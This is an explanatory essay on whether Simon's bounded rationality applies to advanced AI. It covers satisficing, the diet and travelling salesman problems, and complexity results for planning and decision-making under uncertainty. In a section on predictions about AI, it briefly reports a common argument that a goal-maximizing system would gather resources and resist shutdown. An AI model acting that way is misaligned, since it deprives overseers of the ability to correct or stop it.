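# Does Simon's bounded rationality apply to highly capable artificial agents?

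## What is bounded rationality, and what was it an argument against?

Bounded rationality is the idea that real decision makers have limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate, and that a theory of rational choice should start from those limits. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon also helped to found artificial intelligence. In the 1950s he and Allen Newell wrote some of the earliest programs that solved problems by searching for an answer, and he came to regard people and computers as two kinds of information processor. This is one reason to ask whether his argument about people also holds for machines much more capable than any person.

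### Economic man

Simon argued against the model of a person that economists call economic man. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes this figure as having clear and extensive knowledge of his surroundings, a stable and well-organized set of preferences, and enough computational skill to work out which of his available actions gets him highest on his own scale of preferences.

The modern version of economic man maximizes expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and summed. For a prospect P with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

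V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where u(xᵢ) is the value that the chooser puts on an outcome. Take a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, and suppose that the chooser values money at face value. The bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility. The encyclopedia's version has three conditions. First, the chooser can rank any two prospects, and the rankings never run in a circle. Second, for any three ranked prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Third, mixing the same additional prospect into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The theorem assumes the chooser already knows which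 prospects are available, and most of Simon's complaint concerns the earlier stage of finding them.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists four requirements of the classical model. The chooser knows all the alternatives. He knows the consequences of each, or can compute them. He is certain how he values those consequences, now and in the future. And he can compare all consequences, however different, on one consistent measure of utility.

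Simon thought that people in complicated situations meet none of the four conditions. They have to look for alternatives. They know the consequences only roughly, partly because they cannot calculate them and partly because the world is uncertain. They learn what they value from experience (the 1955 paper's example is that nobody knows how well he likes cheese until he has eaten some). They have no single scale for comparing things like a salary and a pleasant climate.

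A faster computer clearly helps with working out consequences, and it helps with finding alternatives wherever a rule can generate them, as the rules of chess do. The benefit of speed is much less obvious for the last two demands, which concern what the chooser wants.

Simon began thinking about bounded rationality in 1934–5, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the objectives, yet they argued constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. They could not do this, however much they calculated, because nobody had measured what a dollar of either bought. The public works head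 saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, and the recreation head saw it as a place where children played together with adult help. Each judged spending by a nearby goal that he could connect to his own actions, a habit that organization theorists call subgoal identification.

### The "as if" defence

Few economists believed that shoppers or managers literally carry out these calculations. Milton Friedman defended the assumption of maximization in 1953 by arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions, so it is enough that people behave as if they maximized. Simon was therefore arguing against both the claim that people maximize and the claim that it does not matter whether they do.

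Simon answered the second claim in his Nobel lecture by arguing that the predictions which had come true did not favour maximizing over its rivals. The best-known prediction is that people buy less of a thing when its price goes up. But Gary Becker, whom Simon did not regard as hostile to the theory, had shown in 1962 that many decision rules produce this pattern, including quite irrational ones, because a higher price changes what people can afford. Simon also teased his colleagues for insisting that businessmen maximize while settling for theories that were merely good enough. He added that researchers can watch people decide, even second by second, so they do not need to infer the process from market totals.

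Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes experiments in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X's and 30% O's, with a reward for each correct guess. Guessing X every time is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does that. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about 70% of the time, which makes them right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The result counts against economic man as a description of people, but it has little to do with computing power, since always guessing X takes no computing. Whatever its cause, the mistake is a fact about human psychology, and one could build a machine that doesn't make it. The part of Simon's case that might carry over to machines concerns problems where the right answer is hard to find.

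### Two meanings of rationality

Simon distinguished two kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality means choosing the action that is actually best for a goal under given conditions, however the agent finds it. Procedural rationality means choosing by a sensible process, given the agent's limits. We can predict what a substantively rational agent will do from its goal and environment alone, but to judge whether an agent is procedurally rational, we have to know how it thinks.

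Simon's example was the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient, given the price and composition of every food. Once the prices and requirements are fixed, there is one right answer, and it is the same for everyone.

*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) gives a first-hand history of the problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published a version with 77 foods and 9 nutritional requirements. He knew of no exact method for solving it, so he invented a shortcut and found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Two years later George Dantzig had devised the simplex method for linear programming, the branch of mathematics that finds the best value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. In the diet problem, these limits define a many-sided region of permitted diets. The method moves from corner to corner of that region,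 never to a more expensive diet, until no neighbouring corner is cheaper. To test it on Stigler's data, nine clerks with hand-operated calculators worked for about 120 man-days and arrived at a cost of $39.69.

Stigler's shortcut produced a diet that cost 24 cents, or 0.6%, more than the best one. His diet was good and procedurally rational, but it was not the substantively rational answer. With better methods and faster machines, a computer now finds the exact answer in a fraction of a second, so Simon's distinction no longer matters in practice for this problem. He knew that other problems were harder, and gave the example of finding the travelling salesman's shortest round trip, which he said was beyond any computer, "present and prospective".

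### Search, satisficing and aspiration levels

Simon argued that people do not maximize in hard cases. They search for alternatives, because they are not given a list, and stop when they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. An option is good enough if it meets the chooser's aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

Simon's example in the 1955 paper was a person selling a house, who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes an offer that reaches it. An economist will object that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both may be very satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, because offers arrive one after another and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next.

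In an appendix, Simon derived the seller's best acceptance price for each day, which equals what she can expect to get if she refuses today's offers and chooses well from tomorrow on. Calculating it requires nearly complete knowledge of how likely each future offer is, but the seller Simon had in mind doesn't have this knowledge. She starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts her price until she accepts an offer, without calculating any probabilities.

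The way aspirations adjust matters as much as the stopping rule. They rise when good options are easy to find, which keeps the chooser from settling for the first mediocre one, and fall when good options are scarce, which more or less guarantees that the search ends. Simon allowed that in the long run such a chooser might do as well as one who optimizes while accounting for the resources spent on searching.

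A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the search instead of lowering the standard, and Simon described a more persistent organism as one that tends to do so. A very capable machine that searches quickly and with little effort would find satisfactory options easily, and by Simon's rule its aspirations should then rise. Satisficing of this kind therefore does not guarantee that the agent will settle for little.

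A satisficer does not need a common measure of value, because it can set a separate standard for each thing it cares about (salary, location and so on) and accept an option that meets them all. It still prefers more to less. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) wrote that a satisficer accepts good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". Such an agent satisfices in search, because looking further would take too much effort. An agent that placed no value on results above some threshold, however easy they were to get, would be satisficing in goals, and Simon's argument gives no reason to expect that.

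### Two ways of coping

People who design decision methods for firms face the same limits as the people who make the decisions. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that they can either simplify the problem until they can compute an exact optimum, or keep it realistic and accept a satisfactory answer.

He had used the first way in work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, published in 1960. A factory faces demand that goes up and down unpredictably. It can keep production and employment steady, but then it has to pay to hold stock as a buffer. Each month's decision affects the next through the stock left over, so an exact solution has to consider whole sequences of decisions under every pattern of demand. Dynamic programming, the general method for this, required far too much computation. Simon and his colleagues instead assumed that every cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows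 with the square of the distance from some ideal level. The best rule is then a simple linear formula, and the factory only has to forecast the average of future sales.

A single month shows why the average is enough. Suppose that the factory makes x units, that demand D is uncertain, and that the cost of a mismatch is (x − D)². The expected cost is

E[(x − D)²] = (x − E[D])² + Var(D)

where E[D] is average demand and Var(D) measures how widely demand scatters around that average. The choice of x affects only the first term, so the best x is the average, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The scatter still costs money, and a better forecast would reduce it, but it does not change the decision.

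Real costs are not exactly quadratic. The hope was that they were close enough for the model's optimum to be a good decision in the factory, and Simon said that users had to check this case by case. He counted optimizing a simplified model as satisficing too, because the firm gets an exact answer to a question slightly different from its own.

Dantzig found that the optimal solution to a badly simplified problem can be absurd. In the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight, he had a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals from more than 500 foods. The program maximized the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus its water, while keeping him under 1,500 calories a day. The first diet looked odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data listed as a weak acid containing no water. When he removed vinegar,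 the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and when he limited those, it included two pounds of bran. His wife eventually put him on her own diet, using the good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

The second way keeps more of the world in the model and gives up finding the optimum. Simon's examples include the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who planned for target values of the important economic variables instead of the best ones, and the heuristic search of early AI programs, which used rules of thumb to pick a few options to examine. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, trace heuristic search partly to Simon's work on satisficing; Newell's contribution came from the mathematician George Pólya's methods for solving problems. Simon thought neither way was better in general.

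### Three predictions about AI

This vocabulary gives three predictions about how a highly capable AI system will act. It may be a maximizer, which picks the option with the highest expected utility; a satisficer, which accepts the first option that meets a set standard; or a heuristic searcher, which uses rules of thumb or learned estimates to select a small part of the options to examine.

An agent can easily be both a heuristic searcher and a satisficer. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two positions he tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. This was heuristic search with a satisficer's stopping rule, because he was looking only for a good move. A player who chose the best of the same lines would instead be maximizing over the few options he had seen. An observer who saw only the moves might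 struggle to tell the two players apart.

Much of the reasoning about advanced AI assumes a maximizer, a system that has some goal and does whatever best serves it. People commonly argue that a capable system of this kind will gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. The assumption is attractive for the same reason economic man was. As Simon said of the classical theory, it lets people predict behaviour from their armchairs, because the goal and the environment fully determine what the agent will do.

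It also makes small errors in the goal look dangerous, since a maximizer will drink the vinegar. A satisficer might find an ordinary menu first and stop there, or it might find the vinegar first. Simon admitted in 1955 that when several options are good enough, his theory could not predict which one a chooser would take, because nobody had a theory of the order in which people examine them. By 1976 he was warning more generally that, outside very simple situations, we cannot expect to predict what a human mind will do unless we know what information it has, how it represents the problem and which algorithms it can use. If the same is true of advanced AI, knowing a system's goal will not be enough to forecast its behaviour.

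## Did Simon mean his argument to cover computers as well as people?

Simon meant his argument to cover computers as well as people. He mentioned computers in the 1955 paper that set out the theory and was still mentioning them forty years later. But his claims about them varied from text to text, and not all of his reasons apply equally well to machines.

### Simon's statements in order of date

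Simon's 1955 phrase "psychological limits of the organism" is the one that most suggests a theory about people alone. He argued that these limits, especially on the ability to calculate and predict, meant human efforts at rationality could only crudely approximate what game theory (the mathematics of choice among rivals) requires. Yet he compared them with physical limits, explaining that an organism's capacity to compute rules out some ways of choosing just as its top speed rules out some actions. Machines also have physical limits such as a top speed, so the comparison could apply to them too.

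At the end of the paper, Simon hoped that his definitions of rational choice, modelled on the way people simplify, would suggest approaches to problems that seemed "far beyond the capacities of existing or prospective computing equipment". Computers that could already find the best answer would have no use for human shortcuts, so the proposal only makes sense if Simon thought that computers were bounded too. He also guessed that on a broad intelligence test, a computer would be a genius where a person was a moron, and vice versa.

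*From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) contains the passage that is easiest to misread. Simon wrote that for most real problems no procedure a person can carry out will find the best solution, but that there is "no logical reason why this needs to be so". He called it an empirical fact about the relation between a very complex world and the modest capacities of the human mind. Someone could quote the sentence to argue that the obstacle is only a mismatch, which a mind with larger capacities might escape.

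Simon thought computers were limited too. Two pages before the "no logical reason" passage, he had written that no computer he could foresee would be able to find the travelling salesman's shortest round trip. Directly after the passage, he added that computers matter because they enlarge "a little bit" the realm in which people can match the complexity of their problems, but that even with a computer's help people soon find themselves outside it. He noted that neither man nor computer had played perfect chess, a far smaller problem than life.

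A program that checked every tour in a travelling salesman problem would eventually find the shortest one, so the only obstacle is time, not logic. Simon contrasted this with the case of an omniscient being, for whom questions of efficiency never arise because it knows everything that follows from a set of premises as soon as it has them. But any real computer needs some minimum time for each addition.

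Simon also thought that people and computers were both basically serial, taking one step after another, and that they shared much the same basic operations of recognizing, storing, copying and comparing symbols. He saw people as just much slower. The serial description is out of date, since modern AI chips carry out huge numbers of calculations at once. But this matters less than it might seem, because a thousand processors can at best finish a job a thousand times sooner, no better than one processor running a thousand times faster.

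By his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon was including computers alongside people. He said that game theory and statistical decision theory (the mathematics of choice under known probabilities) had clarified many ideas but in most cases gave no usable advice, given "the limited computational powers of men and computers". He predicted that the advice would change as computers became more powerful, and that business practice would change with it. He thought this had already begun, since American firms seemed to be holding smaller inventories now that they calculated formally when to reorder and how much.

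Simon did not argue this because he doubted artificial intelligence. In an interview with Staples (1983) in *Computer Intelligence*, he said that he saw "no discernible limits" to the range of things that people could program computers to do. A computer could do all of these things without doing any of them perfectly. In the 1976 paper he had observed that every Class A chess player (a strong club player) was far better than any existing program. That stopped being true long ago, but his argument did not depend on it, because a program can beat every human at chess and still fail to find the best move.

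In *Invariants of Human Behavior*, a 1990 article for psychologists, Simon made the generalization explicit, arguing that if chess, with its 64 squares and six kinds of pieces, is beyond exact computation, we should expect the same of almost any real-world problem. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Some large real-world problems, such as the diet problem, are easy because their structure lets a method skip nearly all of the possibilities.

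Simon's bluntest statement is that "real-world optimization, with or without computers, is impossible". It appears in the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a chapter that grew out of lectures he gave in 1980. He was writing about the business firm, and the computer in that sentence is a tool of the people who run it. He even counted it, along with the brain, as part of the entrepreneur's internal equipment. But on the previous page he had described AI programs themselves as satisficers, because the heuristic search they mostly relied on gave up the optimum so that it could handle jobs, such as factory scheduling, that defeated exact methods "even with the largest computers".

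The same chapter applies the point to whole economies. Simon thought the main advantage of markets was that they avoid calculations no central planner could do, however large its computers. Buyers and sellers decide with local information and need to know little about the rest of the economy except prices.

So Simon held throughout that computers are bounded too. His arguments don't support the word "impossible" for every problem, since he knew that firms solved large linear programs exactly. The word is easier to defend if it describes the full problem a firm faces, before anyone has simplified it.

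### Five obstacles, and what computation does to each

Simon usually gave several reasons together for thinking that people cannot be economic man. People calculate slowly, the number of possibilities explodes as problems grow, the world is uncertain, the chooser isn't given a list of options, and the chooser has no single consistent utility function with which to rank them. More computation would completely remove only the slowness.

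Some human limits come only from slow hardware. The diet problem once took weeks of clerical work and now takes a computer an instant, though the problem itself hasn't changed. Whenever a good method exists and the only difficulty is the number of steps a human has to carry out, Simon's argument doesn't apply to a faster machine. The smaller inventories are an example. Much of everyday human error probably is too, because people often lack the time or patience for calculations that are not hard.

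In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possibilities multiplies with every addition to the problem. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in chess allow 10²⁴ lines of play. A machine that checked a billion lines every second would need about 32 million years to get through them, and one a million times faster would need about 32 years. On Simon's figures, each further move by both sides multiplies the count by about a thousand, so a machine that checks every line must become a thousand times faster to look one move further ahead for each player in the same time.

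More computation would remove this obstacle in principle, since the number of chess positions is finite, but Simon doubted that anyone would ever have enough. His doubt applies to people and machines alike. It depends largely on the assumption that no better method will be found, and one was found for the diet problem.

A chooser can misjudge consequences because it calculates too little or because the world is uncertain, and an example in Simon's 1976 paper separates these causes. John Muth, one of his collaborators on the factory problem, had described a producer who knows enough about supply and demand to forecast the price correctly on average, while random shocks move the actual price above or below the forecast. If the forecast is €10 but the price turns out to be €12, the best quantity to produce, in the sense of substantive rationality, was the one that suits €12. No calculation could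 have identified that quantity, because in Muth's model nothing that happens beforehand gives any sign of the shock.

An agent with the right probabilities can maximize expected utility, and choose well on average, without knowing the actual price. So a machine in Muth's model could meet the expected-utility standard while still failing the stricter one, which requires knowing the price. Outside such models, the probabilities themselves are often unknown, and a faster machine can only learn more from the evidence it has.

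An agent can also gather more evidence. Simon listed this among the sensible responses to uncertainty, along with holding inventory, buying insurance, becoming less dependent on what competitors do, and looking for new options when all the known ones are risky. Another response is to correct mistakes quickly, as when a city that failed to predict a blizzard sends out the snowplows. Simon wrote that in an uncertain world, robust procedures that adapt are worth more than strategies that are optimal only when the forecast is exactly right. This advice applies equally to machines.

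When the uncertainty is about other agents, extra computing power can make things worse. If a market has only a few sellers, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose, and the others are reasoning in the same way. Simon thought that human limits keep this reasoning from going on forever. He wrote that rationality becomes "effectively undefinable" between rivals who could outguess each other without limit.

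Simon used to give students and friends the hot-dog stand problem, a puzzle that Franco Modigliani had devised. One of the choices would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability nobody could work out. The people he asked were extremely reluctant to stay within the choices on offer and kept trying to invent new ones whose results depended less on the event. An exact calculation over the original list would have missed what they thought was the sensible thing to do.

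Simon thought machines could invent options. By 1996 he reported that expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge, had begun to generate alternatives as well as choose among them, and he regarded this as a form of design. More computation helps a program do this if someone can describe the building blocks, because the program can then try combinations. But the number of combinations grows too fast for the program to try them all, so combinatorial explosion is again the obstacle.

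The case is harder when the description of the problem leaves out what matters. The two Milwaukee officials who argued over playground money had different ideas of what a playground was, and a faster search through either man's options would not have found the other's. In his Nobel lecture, Simon stressed how much freedom a problem solver has in setting up the problem before any search begins. Machines can get better at setting up problems, but it isn't obvious that running faster alone makes them better at it.

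**No single consistent utility function.** Simon's evidence for this was about people. By 1996 he was citing a large body of experiments in which human choices were inconsistent and sometimes circular. He also thought that it generally takes a large gain in one respect to make up for a small loss in another, so people's satisfaction depends on how they got to where they are. If a person has no consistent ranking of options, more computing power can't find the best one.

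The lack of a utility function is the one obstacle that design might remove and computation cannot, because a machine's designer can write one down. But Simon's 1955 paper contains a reason for caution. He treated a person who weighs salary against climate as formally similar to a group whose members want different things. Economists deal with the individual's case by imposing a complete ranking on the person's options, but Simon thought nobody had dealt satisfactorily with the group's. A machine that works for many people has the group's problem. Its designers can make it perfectly consistent by picking weights for everyone's interests, but the weights are the designers' choice, and better calculation would not have found them.

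### Do the bounds move, or does the theory carry over as it is?

Recent writers disagree about what AI does to Simon's theory. Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African engineer and AI researcher, argued in *Semi-bounded Rationality* (2013) that AI moves the bounds on rationality outward but doesn't remove them. He traced those bounds to incomplete and imperfect information and to the human brain's inconsistent decisions, and he thought technology could improve on both. Signal processing filters noise out of the data. A component he called the correlation machine estimates missing values from the known ones, and another, the causal machine, relates causes to effects. AI then decides more consistently than a person would.

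Simon could have accepted most of this, since he too expected better computers to change what counts as good advice. He and Marwala differ over how far the limits move. Marwala's remedies address two of the obstacles, missing information and human inconsistency. Estimating a missing value works when the value resembles data the machine has already seen, and it would not help Muth's producer. Filling in data and deciding consistently also do not by themselves reduce the number of combinations to search. Marwala has arguably shown why a firm with AI should decide better than one without it, but not that the firm gets close to the best decision.

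*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a historical version of the moving bound. Symbolic methods are the older style of AI, in which programs reason with explicit concepts and rules. The paper attributes their long dominance to scarce computing power, which forced designers to build highly simplified models of the world and then use explicit reasoning to make up for what the models left out. If that is right, more computing power should change which procedures are sensible, as well as how well they work.

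The paper also treats bounded rationality as a special case of bounded computation. That fits Simon's points about slow hardware and combinatorial explosion but is a poor fit for the rest of his case, because more computing power would not have settled the Milwaukee dispute.

Other writers apply Simon's theory to machines without changing it. *Overview and Challenges of Ambient Systems* (2020) does this for networks of devices built into people's surroundings. It argues that we cannot claim these systems make optimal decisions, because they have limited computing power and face a complex physical world. The paper adds that a system's options depend on its past actions, and it concludes that people cannot predict how these systems will behave. This conclusion goes further than Simon's warning about the human mind, which left some room for prediction.

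*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions. An agent generally cannot work out the best policy over all possible futures, so it has to produce a course of action that looks adequate given what it knows and the resources it has. The paper therefore treats an agent's decisions to stop, to hand part of a job to another program or to ask a human supervisor as decisions about how to spend limited resources on its goal.

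It also affects what it means for a program to be correct. Computer scientists usually ask whether a program's output meets its specification, and treat the time and memory it used as a separate matter. Exceptions include anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return an answer that tends to improve the longer they run. These exceptions seem to be a better guide for an agent with limited time and memory.

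Both papers assume that no system can compute the best policy over all possible futures of an open world. This assumption is safe, and would hold even for a system that outperformed every human at everything. Because it holds for every system, we can learn little from it about how far a given agent falls short of the best policy.

Simon's step from "cannot optimize" to "seeks something adequate" is also less secure than it looks. In the 1996 sentence about optimization being impossible, he concluded that the real economic actor is a satisficer. But an agent that cannot find the best option might still keep searching after it finds an acceptable one. For example, a chess program that searches until its time runs out and then plays the best move it has found falls well short of perfect play, yet it has no aspiration level.

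## Which decision problems are too hard for any computer?

Simon's doubts about computers rested mainly on combinatorial explosion, which a better method can sometimes avoid. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, supports broader conclusions because some of its theorems apply to every possible method.

*Bounded Rationality, Heuristics, Computational Complexity, and Artificial Intelligence* argues that computational complexity theory can give Simon's idea a firmer basis. The paper also suggests a looser notion, organizational intractability, for analytical methods that firms cannot use because managers have too little time and attention. A machine that never tires would avoid much of that difficulty, but the complexity theorems would still apply to it because they depend on the problem, not on who is solving it.

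### How work grows with the size of a problem

A travelling salesman has to visit n cities once each and return home by the shortest route. He has n − 1 choices for the first stop, n − 2 for the next, and so on. This counts every tour twice, once in each direction, so the number of different tours is

(n − 1)! / 2

where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to n − 1. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. A computer that checks a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to get through them. With 21 cities it would need 39 years, and with 25 nearly ten million.

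Computer scientists distinguish between polynomial growth, in which the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and exponential growth, in which each addition to the problem multiplies the work. Finding the nearest neighbour of each of n cities takes about n² comparisons, so doubling the number of cities quadruples the work. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single city doubles the work. In the same amount of time, a machine a thousand times faster could handle about 32 times as many cities with the n² method, but only about ten more cities with the 2ⁿ method.

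The number of tours does not prove that the salesman's problem is hard. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that needs only about n² × 2ⁿ steps. The order of the cities already visited does not affect the best way to finish the tour, so the method keeps only the shortest route for each combination of visited cities and current city. Twenty cities then take about 400 million steps, which the same computer can do in less than a second. But the growth is still exponential, and 60 cities would take about 130,000 years. To prove that a problem is hard, one has to rule out every fast method.

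### NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems

Nobody has proved that the travelling salesman problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, so computer scientists compare problems with one another instead. They first turn each problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a tour shorter than 1,000 km. If the answer is yes, such a tour is a proof, and you can check it by adding up the distances. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof.

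In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Cook showed how to translate any question in NP into a formula that can be made true exactly when the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The salesman's problem is NP-hard because satisfiability translates into it.

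PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so a program with little memory may still run for exponentially long. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try the possible proofs one by one, erasing each before it writes the next. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, including the NP-complete ones.

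In the travelling salesman problem, asking whether some tour is shorter than 1,000 km amounts to asking whether some option meets a fixed aspiration level. An agent that could always answer this quickly, for any distance, could find the length of the shortest tour by trying different distances. So satisficing does not make a hard problem easy if the aspiration level may be close to the best possible result. In Simon's account, much of the reduction in computation comes from lowering the aspiration level.

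### Planning

An ideal agent has to plan, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, provides a simple formal version of this task. It describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which the action makes true or false. The agent knows exactly how the world starts and what each action does.

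Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Part of the difficulty is that plans can be very long. For example, suppose the goal is to turn on a row of 30 switches that all start off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The switches then behave like the digits of a binary counter, so the shortest plan takes 1,073,741,823 actions.

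A planner can decide whether a billion-step plan exists without writing the plan down. To find out whether it can get from state A to state B in a billion steps, it tries every possible state as the halfway point and tests each half the same way. After about 30 halvings it reaches single steps, which it can check directly. The planner needs little memory because it stores only a few states for each halving, but it takes an enormous amount of time because it tries every possible halfway point each time.

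Bylander proved the other half of the theorem by showing that planning actions can simulate the steps of any computer with limited memory. A fast general planner could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. The result holds however the planner works, even if every action has only two preconditions and two postconditions.

Some restrictions make planning easier. If actions can only make conditions true, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem is NP-complete. If actions have no preconditions, finding a plan is easy, but finding the shortest plan is still NP-complete once actions can have two postconditions. In that case, a satisficer who accepts any plan that works has a much easier problem than a maximizer who wants the shortest. But in general both problems are PSPACE-complete, so accepting any plan that works doesn't avoid the difficulty.

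Bylander assumed that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, and added, "Presumably, robots don't have the time to perform intractable computations either."

### Acting on partial information

Real agents usually don't know for certain what their actions will do. The standard model of this uncertainty is a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities and brings a reward. The agent wants a policy, a rule that tells it what to do in each state, with the highest expected total reward. If the agent can always see which state the world is in, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states.

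A Markov decision process can be solved in time polynomial in the number of its states, but that number may be huge. A world with 30 yes-or-no conditions has about a billion states. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that the problem is among the hardest in P, so highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve it very fast. Adding more processors would then help less than one might hope. They found an exception for worlds without chance, where a parallel machine can work very fast.

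The problem gets much harder if the agent sees only clues about the state, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy is then PSPACE-complete when the agent acts for a limited number of steps. They also showed that even unlimited computing in advance would most likely not let the agent follow the best policy afterwards with only polynomial time and memory. This matters for AI systems, whose developers spend heavily on training so that the system can act quickly later. If the result applies, no amount of training can produce a fast and compact system that acts optimally in every problem of this kind.

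To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose that a doctor can either treat a patient or wait each day, and sees each day whether the patient has a fever. A complete plan has to name an action for every series of observations that might occur. It contains one action for the first day, two for the second (one if there is a fever and one if there isn't), four for the third, and so on. Over T days that makes 2ᵀ − 1 entries, each with two possibilities, so the number of plans is

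2^(2ᵀ − 1)

There are about 2 billion possible plans for five days, and a computer checking a billion a second could go through them in two seconds. For six days there are 9 × 10¹⁸, which would take the same computer 292 years. For ten days there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, far more than the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

As with the salesman, this count exaggerates the difficulty. What the doctor should do if the fever continues does not depend on what she would have done if it had stopped, so a program can choose the best action for each history separately, working backwards from the last day. Each day adds one of two actions and one of two observations, so there are 4ᵀ histories. That is about a million for ten days, but about 10¹⁸ for thirty, which would take the same computer 36 years. The program can work through the histories one branch at a time and discard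 each branch after finishing it, so the problem needs a lot of time but not much memory.

Without observations, a plan is a list of T actions, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that this version of the problem is NP-complete. Observations let the agent do better on average, but they make the best policy harder to find, because the agent has to plan for everything it might see.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that considering only plans small enough to write down makes the problem easier in theory but not easy. Working out the expected reward of one small plan is a problem in a class between NP and PSPACE, and finding the best one means searching among many candidates that are each this hard to evaluate. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk examined many variants of planning under uncertainty. These range in difficulty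 from problems in P to PSPACE-complete ones, depending on the form of the plan and the description of the world.

### When there is no deadline

If there is no limit on how long an agent can act, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no general method can solve them, however much time a computer has. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this for the question of whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

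The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move at random among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. It is undecidable whether some string of symbols gives such a machine a high enough chance of finishing in an accepting state. Each symbol corresponds to an action, and the string corresponds to a plan that an agent follows without observing anything. A computer that checks the plans one by one will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever, and no general method can determine when it should stop.

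Decision problems can be undecidable even in a simple world. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, showed that the emptiness problem stays undecidable for one particular 11-state machine, where only the starting probabilities vary.

Madani and colleagues extended the result to several ways of adding up rewards, including the common one in which later rewards count for less. In that case, it is undecidable whether any policy can get more than a given exact amount, but an agent that tolerates a small error can ignore the distant future. If each reward is at most 1 and counts for 10% less with every step, all the rewards after the first hundred steps are worth less than 0.0003 in total. The agent still has to plan a hundred steps ahead, and with two actions and two observations per step, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible histories.

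### Working out what is likely

An agent that sees only clues about the state of the world must also infer that state from them. It does this by Bayesian inference, starting with probabilities for the possible states and revising them as evidence comes in. Computer scientists often represent such problems as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable.

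Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the reason is that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

and let a fair coin decide whether each of A, B and C is true. Add variables for the three brackets and one for the whole formula, each of which follows with certainty from the variables before it. Of the eight ways the coins can land, two make the formula true (only B is true, or only B is false), so the probability that it is true is ¼. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when some choice satisfies it. A program that could always compute the probability quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ ways for the coins to land.

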